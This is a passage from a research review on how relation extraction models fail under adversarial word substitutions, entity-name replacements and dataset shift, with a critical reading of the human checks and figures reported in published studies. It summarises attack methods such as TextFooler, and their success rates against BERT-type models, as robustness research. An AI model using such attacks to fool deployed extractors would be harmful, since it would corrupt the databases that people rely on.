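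The supply of replacement words probably matters as much. WordNet has only a few synonyms for many words, while TextFooler's embedding offers many more candidates, including related words with a different meaning. PWWS also relies on WordNet, and its success rate was below 40% in both studies that tested it on Wiki80.

Without a similarity threshold, attacks should succeed more often. Jiang and colleagues set no minimum similarity for this reason, but their success rate was still lower than that of Li and colleagues, who kept TextFooler's limits.

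The closest match between the two studies is the TextBugger attack on Wiki80. It overturned 72.6% of FineCL's correct answers, but an average of 34.0% for the three models tested by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues built on the code of *Normal vs. Adversarial*, so they probably kept the entities fixed. They also used a different software library. Because the studies differ in model, library and probably whether the attack could change the entities, these results can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

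The "no relation" class explains much of the difference between datasets. Most TACRED sentences belong to this class, while Wiki80 doesn't have it. To change a correct answer on one of these sentences, an attack has to make the model predict a relation that is not there, which seems harder than hiding a real one. A program that always answers "no relation" would lose no accuracy under any attack. PCNN scores only two points higher than such a program on unaltered TACRED sentences, and it loses the least accuracy of the three models.

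The TACRED averages may therefore hide much larger losses on sentences that state a relation, which matter most to a fact-gathering system. Only 3,325 test sentences state one. BertEntity lost 2,050 of its roughly 13,718 correct answers, or 14.9%. If all the losses were on sentences that state a relation, the attack overturned at least 62% of the model's correct answers there, and if they were all on "no relation" sentences, it overturned none of them. The standard BERT model lost 3,508 correct answers, so at least 183 of its losses were on "no relation" sentences. Neither study breaks its results down by class, so the actual split is unknown.

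### Do altered texts keep their meaning?

Similarity scores can't show whether the original label still applies to an altered text, so people have to check. Most researchers who have used human checks worked on sentiment, where the label is just positive or negative.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), ten crowd workers compared each original review with its altered version side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Passing required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. TextFooler changed one review's description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

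Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, the average ratings rose to about 4, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the limit on whole-text similarity and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

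More than 5% to 15% of the original attacks may have been valid, because a strict limit also rejects some good replacements. A better search can also find more of the good replacements that remain. Under the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the film reviews, though it needed over 160 times as many queries. Some of the attacks that passed exposed obvious faults. For example, BERT rated a review that began "Skip the film" as negative, but rated it as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

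In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT. Combining these judgements with a probability analysis, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Training on data similar to the attacks prevented many of them, and a further processing step cut the success rates below 5%.

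A standard that requires every substitution to be sound is harder to meet when a text has more of them. If each substitution had a 50% chance of preserving the meaning, a text with five would have a 3% chance of passing. Relation sentences are short, and an attack that changes 12% of a 19-word sentence replaces about two words, so the same standard should reject fewer altered relation sentences.

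A change in meaning doesn't always change the label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this directly with 378 people, nine attacks and over 3,000 short reviews. People chose the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The attacks differed greatly:

- TextFooler: 85.9%
- PWWS: 74.8%
- BAE: 55.4%, when guessing would give 50%

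TextFooler's result is close to that for unaltered reviews, even though people rated its texts only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the original meaning. Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the changed texts and 21.4% of the originals. These figures come from a sample that Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced by the share of words changed, so an attack's typical output may do better or worse.

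This explains most of the disagreement with Hauser and colleagues. A review can lose part of its meaning and still be clearly negative. An altered review is a valid test of a classifier if its correct label stays the same, and most of TextFooler's sentiment examples meet that condition.

Bad grammar is a weaker sign that a text has lost its original meaning, because word substitutions chosen by people also add errors. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), TextFooler added grammatical errors to 56.5% of reviews, and people added them to 34.7%.

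More recent work uses language models as judges. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to text, such as typos, dropped words and synonyms, that are meant to preserve its meaning. A language model judged that 74% of the word-level changes did. The test used only six input texts and none of the changes came from an attack, so it is weak evidence of how often TextFooler preserves meaning. But the judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with a similarity score of the kind that attacks use, so a similarity threshold will let through some changes that the judge would reject.

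### When one word carries the relation

A sentence may state a relation with a single verb or preposition, so one bad replacement can remove the relation, whereas a film review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion. In 62% to 70% of the successful attacks by Jiang and colleagues, one of the changed words was the grammatical root of the sentence, which is usually the main verb.

Prepositions are a particular problem because few of them have real synonyms. In Ul Haq and colleagues' example where "from" became "against", the original sentence described a paper that "is constructed from a portion of a thesis", and the correct relation between "paper" and "thesis" was Entity-Origin. The program also changed "constructed" to "manufactured", and the model switched to Product-Producer with 82.1% confidence.

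The altered sentence no longer states that the paper came from the thesis. A reader might guess it, but "Other" would also be a reasonable answer. The model's answer, Product-Producer, is still wrong, since a thesis does not manufacture anything. However, the model's mistake was to predict with confidence a relation that the sentence does not state, rather than to miss Entity-Origin when it was expressed in different words.

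Two attacks on one TACRED sentence show the difference between a valid and an invalid change. The sentence quotes Sue Hodson, "director of literary manuscripts at the Huntington Library", on how a man named Clayton helped to archive a collection. The correct relation is that Hodson is a senior member or employee of the library. A version of the attack by Jiang and colleagues changed "also" to "likewise" and "helped" to "aided". Neither word concerns Hodson's job, but PCNN switched to "no relation". PWWS got the same result by changing "director" to "theater". Both count as successful attacks, although "no relation" is a defensible answer to the PWWS version because a "theater of literary manuscripts" is not a job.

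### What readers made of altered relation sentences

Two of the three studies asked people to label altered sentences, while the third, by Li and colleagues, included no human check. In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues had two groups of five graduate students read 100 altered sentences per dataset, mixed with the originals. Jiang and colleagues had 12 volunteers, mostly graduate students, label 120 TACRED sentences that had fooled a model.

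These are the percentages of sentences that the students in 2021 labelled correctly, with the average similarity between original and altered sentences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Model attacked | Originals | Altered sentences | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | Convolutional network | 94.5 | 92.3 | 0.81 |
| SemEval | LSTM with attention | 90.1 | 88.4 | 0.70 |
| SemEval | R-BERT | 98.1 | 75.3 | 0.67 |
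| TACRED | PA-LSTM | 90.6 | 89.2 | 0.86 |
| TACRED | C-GCN with PA-LSTM | 95.3 | 90.1 | 0.81 |
| TACRED | SpanBERT | 94.6 | 85.1 | 0.76 |

People were almost 23 points less accurate on the sentences altered to fool R-BERT than on the originals, so Ul Haq and colleagues' conclusion that people classified the altered sentences almost as well does not hold for that model. The next largest drop was 9.5 points, for SpanBERT. These were the two strongest models. The program had to change more words to fool them, and the resulting sentences were the least similar to the originals. Attacking a robust model seems to produce more sentences whose original label is no longer correct, so the measured fall in accuracy probably exaggerates the weakness of the best models most.

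Some details of this check are unclear. The description mentions only sentences the program altered to fool R-BERT and SpanBERT, but the results cover all six models. The results also seem to combine character and word changes, because the model accuracies listed beside them are averages of the two. Readers can usually understand a misspelled word, so they may have done worse on the sentences with replaced words than the table suggests.

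For each sentence, the volunteers in 2023 chose between the correct relation and the three labels that the model most often confused with it. They were right 85.3% of the time, about as often as someone who knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest. Jiang and colleagues say in the paper's introduction that all 12 volunteers agreed on the correct relation for 85.3% of the texts, but no whole number out of 120 gives that percentage (102 would be 85.0% and 103 would be 85.8%). However, 1,228 correct answers out of 1,440 (12 volunteers times 120 sentences) would give 85.3%. The figure is therefore more likely an average over individual answers, in which case the share of sentences that everyone got right must be lower.

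The volunteers did not label any original sentences for comparison. Some of their errors may come from faulty labels in TACRED, which Alt and colleagues had documented three years earlier. Many of the volunteers were not native English speakers, but this may not matter much, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no effect of language proficiency on how well people labelled altered reviews.

A more serious weakness is that the answer options seem to have come only from TACRED's named relations. If so, a volunteer who thought the altered sentence no longer stated any relation had no way to say so, and would probably have picked the most likely of the four options from the two names alone. The 2021 check used the original sentences as a control, so it gives the better estimate of how often an altered sentence loses its label, even though some of its details are unclear.

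In a separate test, the volunteers rated 60 sentences from each attack for grammar and fluency on a scale from 0 to 5. The noun-and-verb attack averaged 3.52, PWWS 3.05 and TextBugger 2.75. The paper prints the output of the two older attacks, PWWS and TextBugger, in lower case, which may have reduced their scores if the volunteers saw it that way.

### Does an attack have to look natural?

Some attackers have no reason to hide their changes. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal copies of documents. Their readers know that someone altered the text to get it past a filter and do not mind as long as they can understand it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that the right criteria depend on the threat model, although they argue that most attacks would fail where people read the text.

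Relation extractors often process text that no person checks. Someone who wants to keep a business partnership out of an automatically built database could describe it in clumsy English, and the clumsiness would matter only if a person read it. The 60% of altered reviews that looked suspicious to readers are still relevant evidence for such cases, as is a sentence with "hubby" in place of "husband".

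This argument covers only sentences that are odd but still state the relation, which "theater of literary manuscripts" does not. If someone hides a fact by no longer stating it, the extractor's answer of "no relation" is correct. A meaningless sentence can still reveal a fault if the model confidently assigns it a relation, as in the thesis example. That fault is different from failing to recognise a paraphrase, but a single accuracy figure combines the two.

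### The losses that remain

The human checks allow a rough correction. In the 2021 study, R-BERT misclassified about 78% of the altered SemEval sentences, and readers mislabelled 24.7% of them. Even if R-BERT also misclassified every sentence that readers mislabelled, the errors that only the model made would still cover about 54% of the sentences. For SpanBERT on TACRED, the corresponding minimum is about 64%.

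These minimums include misspelled words. If readers had labelled the misspelled sentences as accurately as the originals, they would have correctly labelled only about 52% of the sentences with word changes. R-BERT's minimum loss for word changes would then still be about 32% on sentences that it had first answered correctly. This assumption is pessimistic, and the estimate also depends on the study's accuracy figures, which don't fully agree with one another.

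For the noun-and-verb attack, multiplying the success rate by 85.3%, the share of human answers that were correct, reduces the average loss on TACRED from 15.7% to about 13%. For the standard BERT model, the loss falls from 25.8% to 22%. If the same share of Wiki80 sentences kept their label, which nobody tested, the average loss there would be about 26% instead of 30.8%.

The 91% loss for FineCL is the hardest to correct. TextFooler's sentiment examples kept their label almost as often as unaltered reviews, and if that also held for relations, the loss would still be close to 90%. If the stricter limits of Morris and colleagues had the same effect on relations as on sentiment, the loss would be between 5% and 15%. The 91% figure shows that TextFooler can nearly always change FineCL's answers, but finding out how many of the new answers are wrong would require a human check of the altered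 sentences.

The evidence supports a real loss of between an eighth and a quarter of correct answers when a program replaces only nouns and verbs, and probably a larger loss when the program is less restricted. Some of these failures follow very small changes. For example, PCNN no longer identified Sue Hodson's job after "helped" became "aided" and "also" became "likewise".

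## Which cues do the models rely on?

A model that fails when one or two minor words are changed seems to rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data without expressing the relation. Researchers have documented two kinds in relation extractors, entity names and trigger words such as "born" that often occur with a particular label.

### What the names give away

In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained relation extractors on altered TACRED sentences and measured their F1 scores. Some models saw only the two names, some saw only the text around them, and others saw the text with each name replaced by its type, such as "person" or "date".

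| Model | Whole sentence | Text and types | Text only | Names only | Types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 54.7 | 59.1 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 29.5 |
| BERT | 68.3 | 68.6 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 27.7 |
| MTB, a BERT with extra pre-training for relations | 69.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 30.4 |

Given only the names, a BERT model reached two thirds of its score with the full text. Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in a name is its type, because replacing names with types did not lower BERT's score. But BERT scored 19 points higher with names alone than with types alone, so names must carry other information too. This could be a finer type, such as "university" where the label is only "organization", or something BERT memorized about the name from the training data. In one of their examples, a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT predicted that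 she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" occurred only with the state-of-residence label.

On Wiki80, names alone gave 78.1% accuracy, against 91.3% for whole sentences and about 1% for guessing. Names helped much less on ChemProt, a set of sentences about chemicals and proteins, where BERT's F1 was 46.3 from names and 77.7 from the text. The amount of training data also matters. With only 1% of the TACRED training sentences, BERT scored 22.0 from names and 21.1 from whole sentences, so the words around the names did not improve its score.

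The text holds more evidence of a relation than the names do, but models trained in the ordinary way perform poorly when the names are hidden. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, concluded that names contribute more than text. Their BERT model scored 42.9 on TACRED from names alone and 36.6 from text with the names hidden. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020), a review of the field, also reports cases in which names beat text. But Li and colleagues had trained their model on whole sentences, so its training included no sentences with the names hidden. When they hid half of the names during training, the score from text alone rose to 55.8, while the score from names stayed at 42.9.

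TACRED makes names unusually easy for models to exploit. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset's 15,509 test sentences have only 420 different subjects, and that one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 of them. It also reports that LUKE, a BERT-type model with extra training on entities, predicts the correct label from names alone in more than 70% of sentences. If that figure includes the "no relation" sentences, it is less striking, since always answering "no relation" would be right 78.6% of the time.

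*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) suggests how a name can dominate a model's prediction. It studied sentiment classification of film reviews in which actors' names served as the shortcut. Some attention heads, the components that control which words a model draws on, focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the full review. Relation extractors may work similarly, but the experiment covered only sentiment.

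### Replacing the names

If a model depends on names, changing them should cause errors even when the rest of the sentence stays the same. In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) tried four kinds of replacement on 6,277 TACRED test sentences. They applied each kind to the subject, the object or both, which gave 12 altered test sets. The examples below all start from "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa". The scores are F1 averaged over six models, one of them in two versions, compared with 68.0 on the standard test.

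| Replacement | Source of the new name | Example | Subject changed | Object changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | The same position in a sentence with the same relation | Michelangelo painted the Scream | 53.8 | 50.1 | 48.1 |
| Same type | An entity of the same type from a sentence with another relation | Barack Obama painted the Balloon Girl | 50.5 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| Different type | An entity of another type from a sentence with another relation | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 40.1 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
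| Mask | A blank marker | (blank) painted (blank) | 33.5 | 20.6 | 14.5 |

The same-role and same-type replacements leave the correct label unchanged. The new sentence may be false, but it still says that someone painted something.

Replacing an entity with one of a different type can change the correct label. If "Italy" becomes "Rome" in "He lives in Italy", the correct label changes from country of residence to city of residence. Nolano and colleagues estimate that this happens in 1% to 7% of the altered sentences for the relations concerned, but they count only switches to a similar relation. Many TACRED labels also require particular entity types, so "no relation" is a reasonable answer if a company replaces one of the spouses in a marriage. Masking has a different problem, because a reader can't tell whether the blank in "He lives in (blank)" is a city or a country.

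Nolano and colleagues report that F1 falls from 68.0 to an average of 35.0 across all 12 test sets, a loss of 48.5%. Over the six sets with same-role and same-type replacements, the average F1 is 47.9, a loss of about 30%. The 30% figure is a better measure of reliance on names, but it may still be too high. The 68.0 seems to come from the full test set, whereas the altered sets leave out every sentence with an entity that has no Wikidata entry, such as a pronoun.

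The result for SpanBERT also looks doubtful. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, note that SpanBERT's developers replaced names with their types before giving sentences to the model. With that setup, swapping a name for another of the same type doesn't change the input. Yet SpanBERT's F1 fell from 70.8 to 42.4 in the mildest test, which replaced only the subject with a name from the same role. Nolano and colleagues may have run SpanBERT on sentences with the names left in. Zhou and Chen's model and LUKE each lost only about three points in the mildest test. When both names were replaced with others of the same type, LUKE lost 15 points and Zhou and Chen's model lost 24.

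Wang and colleagues also kept the entity type when they replaced names, but their method was more like an attack. Their program replaced people and organisations with random names from a list of about 927,000 taken from Wikipedia. If the model still answered correctly, the program tried again, up to 200 times. LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0, and that of Zhou and Chen's model fell from 74.6 to 49.3. The paper reports a relative loss of 44% for LUKE, but the loss calculated from these scores is 38%.

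This procedure comes close to measuring the worst case. Suppose a model handles a sentence correctly with 99 out of 100 random names. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts causes an error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, so the sentence would probably count as a failure.

Replacing a name once at random does less damage than replacing names until the model fails. Li and colleagues (2020) found that BERT's F1 on TACRED fell from 67.5 to 57.8 when they replaced names with others of the same type, and to 60.4 when they changed the words between the entities. They checked 200 of the altered sentences by hand and found only two with a wrong label. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, followed the method of Wang and colleagues, but LUKE's F1 fell only from 71.1 to 63.8, which suggests that they did not keep replacing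 names until the model failed. A loss of 7 to 10 points is therefore a fair estimate for an unfamiliar name in ordinary use, and the larger losses apply when someone searches for a name that makes the model fail.

Two of the failures that Wang and colleagues show involve parents and children with the same surname. One sentence describes Assaf Ramon as "the son of" Ilan Ramon. After the program replaced both men's names with unrelated ones, LUKE predicted "no relation", although the sentence still contained "the son of". In another sentence, about a loan agreement, the program inserted the names American Association of University Women and its Willingboro Chapter. LUKE predicted "members", as it did when given only the names.

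Word-level attacks also tend to change entities. In *READ*, Li and colleagues counted which words TextFooler changed when it attacked FineCL. On Wiki80, 36.4% of the changed words belonged to entities, which made up only 17.4% of the text. The figures were 38.0% against 12.0% on SemEval, and 12.7% against 9.2% on Re-TACRED. The success rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for changes to entities than for changes to other words.

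Part of this gap comes from the attack, because TextFooler never changes stop words and few names contain any. If half of the words outside the entities were stop words, entities would account for about 30% of the words it could change on Wiki80, 21% on SemEval and 17% on Re-TACRED. The preference for names would still be large on SemEval, but small on Wiki80 and absent on Re-TACRED.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

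A model can get the right answer from a trigger word such as "born" while ignoring which entities the word applies to. In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a sentence that begins "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John" and goes on to mention John's wife, Mary. A program that answers "date of birth" whenever the sentence contains "born" and the marked pair is a person and a date would be right for Ed and 1561, but it would give the same answer for John and 1561.

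The answer is correct for Ed and 1561 but wrong for John and 1561 and for Mary and 1561, because the rule never checks who was born. On a test of 100 sentences like this one, the program scores 100% if the test marks only the true pair in each sentence, and 33% if it marks all three pairs.

TACRED resembles the easier test. Only 17.2% of its sentences have more than one labelled pair, and only 3.46% have pairs with different labels. Its developers also chose pairs in a way that made a related pair more likely to receive a label than an unrelated pair of the same types in the same sentence. Most "no relation" examples therefore come from sentences that don't mention the relation. A model can do well on these examples by detecting that the relation is absent, so training on them does little to make it learn which entities a trigger word connects. A model that relies on this shortcut can also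 score well on a test set drawn from the same data.

To expose it, Rosenman and colleagues ran a SpanBERT extractor over Wikipedia and looked for sentences where the extractor assigned the same relation to two entity pairs, since at least one of those answers was probably wrong. They then labelled every suitable pair by hand, producing 10,844 cases in 3,000 sentences. The table gives each model's accuracy on pairs that have the relation and on pairs that don't.

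| Model | F1 on TACRED | Accuracy, relation holds | Accuracy, relation does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 89.7 | 42.5 |
| BERT | 67.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 |
| SpanBERT trained to answer questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 78.7 |

The question-answering model was trained on a different dataset. To test a pair, it answered questions such as "Who founded FB?", and the relation counted as present if an answer matched the marked entity. It scored almost 12 points lower than the ordinary SpanBERT on TACRED but was far better at rejecting false pairs, which the TACRED score doesn't reflect.

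The 42.5% for SpanBERT is higher than its error rate on ordinary text, because Rosenman and colleagues chose sentences on which that model had probably failed. They did not use the other extractors to choose sentences, yet those extractors still wrongly accepted 35% to 37% of the false pairs.

Models can also rely on entity types. "Religion" is the only TACRED relation between a person and a religion, so a model may report it whenever both appear. Rosenman and colleagues ran a RoBERTa extractor on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mention a person and a religion, and it reported the relation in 8,156 of them. They checked 100 of these answers and found 42 wrong; at that rate, about 3,400 of the 8,156 would be false.

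### Tracing errors to particular words

In the 2020 study, Li and colleagues tested trigger words as part of a toolkit called DiagnoseRE. In their example from Wiki80, a model can link the word "airport" to the relation between a place and the transport hub that serves it, and may then miss the same relation in a sentence about a train station. When they replaced frequent words with rare ones, BERT's accuracy on Wiki80 fell from 86.2% to 80.2%, and its F1 on TACRED from 67.5 to 64.7.

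They also hid the one or two words with the most influence on the answer and counted "no relation" as correct. BERT gave that answer in only 32.6% of cases with one word hidden and 45.1% with two. This test is weaker than it looks, because nobody checked whether the altered sentences still expressed the relation. If only "in" is hidden in "Hanks lived in New York City", a reader can still tell where he lived.

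To find the influential words, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to the model's output. In *Normal vs. Adversarial*, Li and colleagues applied the same method to attacked sentences. The calculation starts from a blank input and moves towards the real sentence in m small steps. At each step, it measures how strongly the output F responds to a small change in the word:

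IG(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ᵢF(b + (j/m)(x − b))

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i, bᵢ is its blank counterpart, and ∇ᵢF is the gradient, which measures how strongly F responds to changes in xᵢ. A large result means the word had a large influence.

On Wiki80, 83% to 92% of the successful attacks changed at least one of the three most influential words outside the entities, compared with 63% to 79% on TACRED. Li and colleagues examined the new words and found two likely causes of error.

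The first cue was a superficial link between the new word and the wrong label. In a sentence about Mia Farrow, an attack changed "had" to "birth", so that it began "Actress Mia Farrow birth Vidal Sassoon give her the look". The model switched from "no relation" to "parents", because "birth" often occurs with that label in the training data. Li and colleagues found such links in 2,248 of 3,868 altered TACRED sentences, or 58%. These sentences all came from attacking one model with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose its changes and succeeded on only 4% of sentences. The 58% may not apply to attacks such as TextFooler, which choose words differently.

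The second cause was unfamiliar vocabulary. Depending on the attack and the dataset, 40% to 55% of the altered sentences contained a word that never appeared in the training set. If a model has learned to recognise a relation from a few common words, replacing one of them with a rare synonym removes a cue without supplying another. This would help explain why synonyms worked so well on TACRED in the 2021 attack by Ul Haq and colleagues.

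### When is it right to use a name?

Human readers use names and types too. Peng and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them, the text stated the relation clearly and the model missed it. In another 31%, the text around the names gave no clue to the relation. For example, a sentence about the leader of "the Baptist group" reveals her religion only through the word "Baptist". In the remaining 27%, hiding the names made the sentence ambiguous. For example, a reader has to know what Iraq is to tell that someone transferred to "Camp Hope, Iraq" now lives in a country rather than a state. By this count, a person would also have needed the names in 58% of the cases.

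Zhou and Chen argue that hiding names discards useful knowledge. They tested models on the 4,599 TACRED sentences whose entities never occurred in the training set, so that memorised names could not help. BERT scored 75.8 with names and types and 75.2 with types alone. On the corresponding Re-TACRED sentences, the scores were 87.0 and 83.8. RoBERTa scored over nine points higher with names in both tests, but it performs poorly with the special markers that replaced them, so BERT gives the fairer comparison. Some of these entities may still have appeared in the general text used for BERT's earlier training.

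Mensah and colleagues also found evidence for keeping names. They compared ordinary LUKE and RoBERTa models with versions that had the names hidden, on general, financial and biomedical text. The versions without names scored lower in all six comparisons, both on the original sentences and after the names were changed.

A model can reasonably use names to help interpret what a sentence states, but not as a substitute for it. The type of a name can rule out impossible relations and show whether a place is a city or a country. Using a name is an error when it leads the model to report a relation that the text doesn't state, even a true one, or to overlook one that it does. Peng and colleagues mention a sentence in which Elon Musk answers reporters' questions at a SpaceX press conference. He did found the company, but the sentence doesn't say so, and a database that cites it as the source would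 mislead its users.

Names that make a statement implausible are a harder case. If a sentence says that Barack Obama painted the Mona Lisa, a model that answers "no relation" keeps a false fact out of the database. But a model that rejects implausible statements would also reject true reports about unexpected pairs, such as a merger between two companies that had never been mentioned together. A separate step is a better place to check whether statements are true.

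*Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents* (Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues, 2023) compares how much of a sentence people and models need to identify a relation. Two people first saw only the marked words from 220 news and conversation excerpts, and could ask for more of the sentence until they were sure of the relation. They could rarely decide from the marked words alone, but a RoBERTa model often classified the relation from those words with high confidence. Its F1 was 86 in these cases and 77 in the rest, so relying on the marked words raised its test score.

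However, the same marked words can have different relations in different sentences. "Wife" and "one" refer to a married couple in "the wife of one of my friends", but not in "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers". Klöser and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the text around 24 marked pairs so that the relation changed. The model changed its answer 84% of the time for pairs where it had needed the surrounding text, but only 41% of the time for pairs where it had decided from the marked words alone. The test was small, and the rate varied widely from pair to pair.

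Zhou and Chen suspect that some of TACRED's original crowd workers judged the two entities without reading the whole sentence. In their experiments, adding entity types to the input raised F1 by 3.1 to 3.9 points on TACRED, but by only 0.5 to 1.5 points after they removed test sentences whose labels Re-TACRED had changed. If they are right, a model that takes the same shortcut gets credit for repeating the workers' mistakes.

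Mensah and colleagues tried to measure how far a model leans on names in each sentence. Their method, which is also meant to reduce that reliance, replaces the fixed representation x of an entity word with a mixture:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5z, where z is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²

The model learns μ and σ² during training. A small variance keeps the entity's representation precise, which Mensah and colleagues interpret as reliance on the entity. A large variance makes it less precise, so the model has to use more of the context. On REFinD, a set of financial sentences, relations between people and their job titles were common at low variance, and the founding dates of companies were common at high variance. This is plausible because a person and a job title almost determine the relation, while a date and a company could be related in many ways.

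Mensah and colleagues say a wide distribution means the model knows little about an entity, so unfamiliar names should have raised the variance. Instead, when the names changed, the share of sentences with a variance below 0.1 rose from 4.6% to 13.2% for LUKE. They interpret this as stronger reliance on entities, but it could also mean that the variance doesn't measure reliance very well. They did not compare it with a direct test of reliance, such as whether changing the names in a low-variance sentence is more likely to change the model's answer.

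## Does accuracy hold on ordinary text from a new source?

Few deployed extractors will ever face an attacker, but almost all process text that differs from their training data, which is called distribution shift. Researchers usually measure its effect by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another, without altering any sentences. Extractors lose a good deal of accuracy in these tests, though part of the loss arises because the datasets have different standards for a correct answer.

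### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Arzt and colleagues ran such a test with three datasets, NYT, TACRED-RE and Biographical. TACRED-RE is the version of TACRED whose labels Alt and colleagues corrected. Biographical has about 346,000 Wikipedia sentences, which software labelled by matching them to database entries. The test covered only relations about a person's life, because NYT and TACRED-RE share only two other relations.

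Arzt and colleagues made the labels comparable by merging TACRED-RE's finer relations, so that city, state and country of birth all became "place of birth". NYT and TACRED-RE then shared six labels: children, religion, place lived, place of birth, place of death and "no relation". Biographical has all of these except religion and place lived. Arzt and colleagues also cut the "no relation" class to about half of each dataset.

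The study fine-tuned two models, DeBERTa (a BERT-type encoder) and LLaMA 3.1 8B (a generative model). It also prompted LLaMA without further training, with either five solved examples or none. Scores are macro F1 from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.01 is one point on the 0-to-100 scale used elsewhere.

| Model | Source of training data or examples | Tested on NYT | Tested on TACRED-RE | Tested on Biographical |
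|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | NYT | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | NYT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA, five examples | NYT | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | TACRED-RE | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | TACRED-RE | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA, five examples | TACRED-RE | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA, no examples | None | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The models trained on NYT lost the most. LLaMA fell from 0.87 on NYT to 0.45 on TACRED-RE, and DeBERTa from 0.81 to 0.26. The models trained on TACRED-RE lost about 20 points when tested on NYT.

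These falls also reflect how hard each test set is, so it is fairer to compare two versions of a model on the same test. On TACRED-RE, LLaMA scored 0.82 when trained there and 0.45 when trained on NYT, a loss of 37 points. On NYT, the corresponding loss was 25 points. On Biographical, LLaMA scored 0.79 when trained there and lost only 10 points when trained on TACRED-RE instead.

The losses are smaller in micro F1. LLaMA scored 0.74 when trained on NYT and tested on TACRED-RE, and 0.78 in the other direction. Models trained on the target dataset scored 0.89 on TACRED-RE and 0.94 on NYT, so the loss is about a sixth each way. However, the scores for models trained on the target dataset cover more relations, and all four scores include credit for correct "no relation" answers.

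Most of the drop in performance from NYT to TACRED-RE was in recall. LLaMA found 31% of the places where people had lived, and 71% of its answers for that relation were right. It found 14% of the parent-child relations, and all of its answers there were right. A database built with this model would be missing many relations but would contain comparatively few false ones.

LLaMA without examples scored 0.58, which is higher than the TACRED-RE score of any model adapted to NYT, but this is a poor indicator of how well it would work in practice. When LLaMA had to choose among all 26 biographical labels in TACRED-RE, it recognised only 1% of the "no relation" sentences, and its micro F1 was 0.17.

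### Does a high score at home predict good transfer?

Arzt and colleagues conclude that a higher score on a model's own dataset does not indicate better transfer, and often means that the model has learned the quirks of that dataset. In their comparison of training sets, models fine-tuned on NYT scored higher on their own dataset than models fine-tuned on TACRED-RE did on theirs, but did worse on Biographical, which was new to both.

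The evidence for choosing one model over another is weaker. LLaMA beat DeBERTa when both were trained and tested on the same dataset, whether NYT or TACRED-RE, and in three of the four transfers to a different dataset. The exception was training on NYT and testing on Biographical, where LLaMA scored 0.30 and DeBERTa scored 0.48. Arzt and colleagues suggest that LLaMA, the larger model, had fitted NYT's labelling errors more closely. They fine-tuned each model only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

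They attribute the poor transfer from NYT mainly to errors in its automatic labels. A change of genre is an unlikely explanation, since NYT and TACRED-RE both contain news. Models trained on TACRED-RE also did better on Biographical, even though Biographical shares more vocabulary with NYT. LLaMA transferred better when prompted with five NYT examples than when fine-tuned on thousands of NYT sentences, whereas with TACRED-RE, fine-tuning worked better. This is consistent with many NYT labels being wrong, because a model that learns more from such labels also learns more errors.

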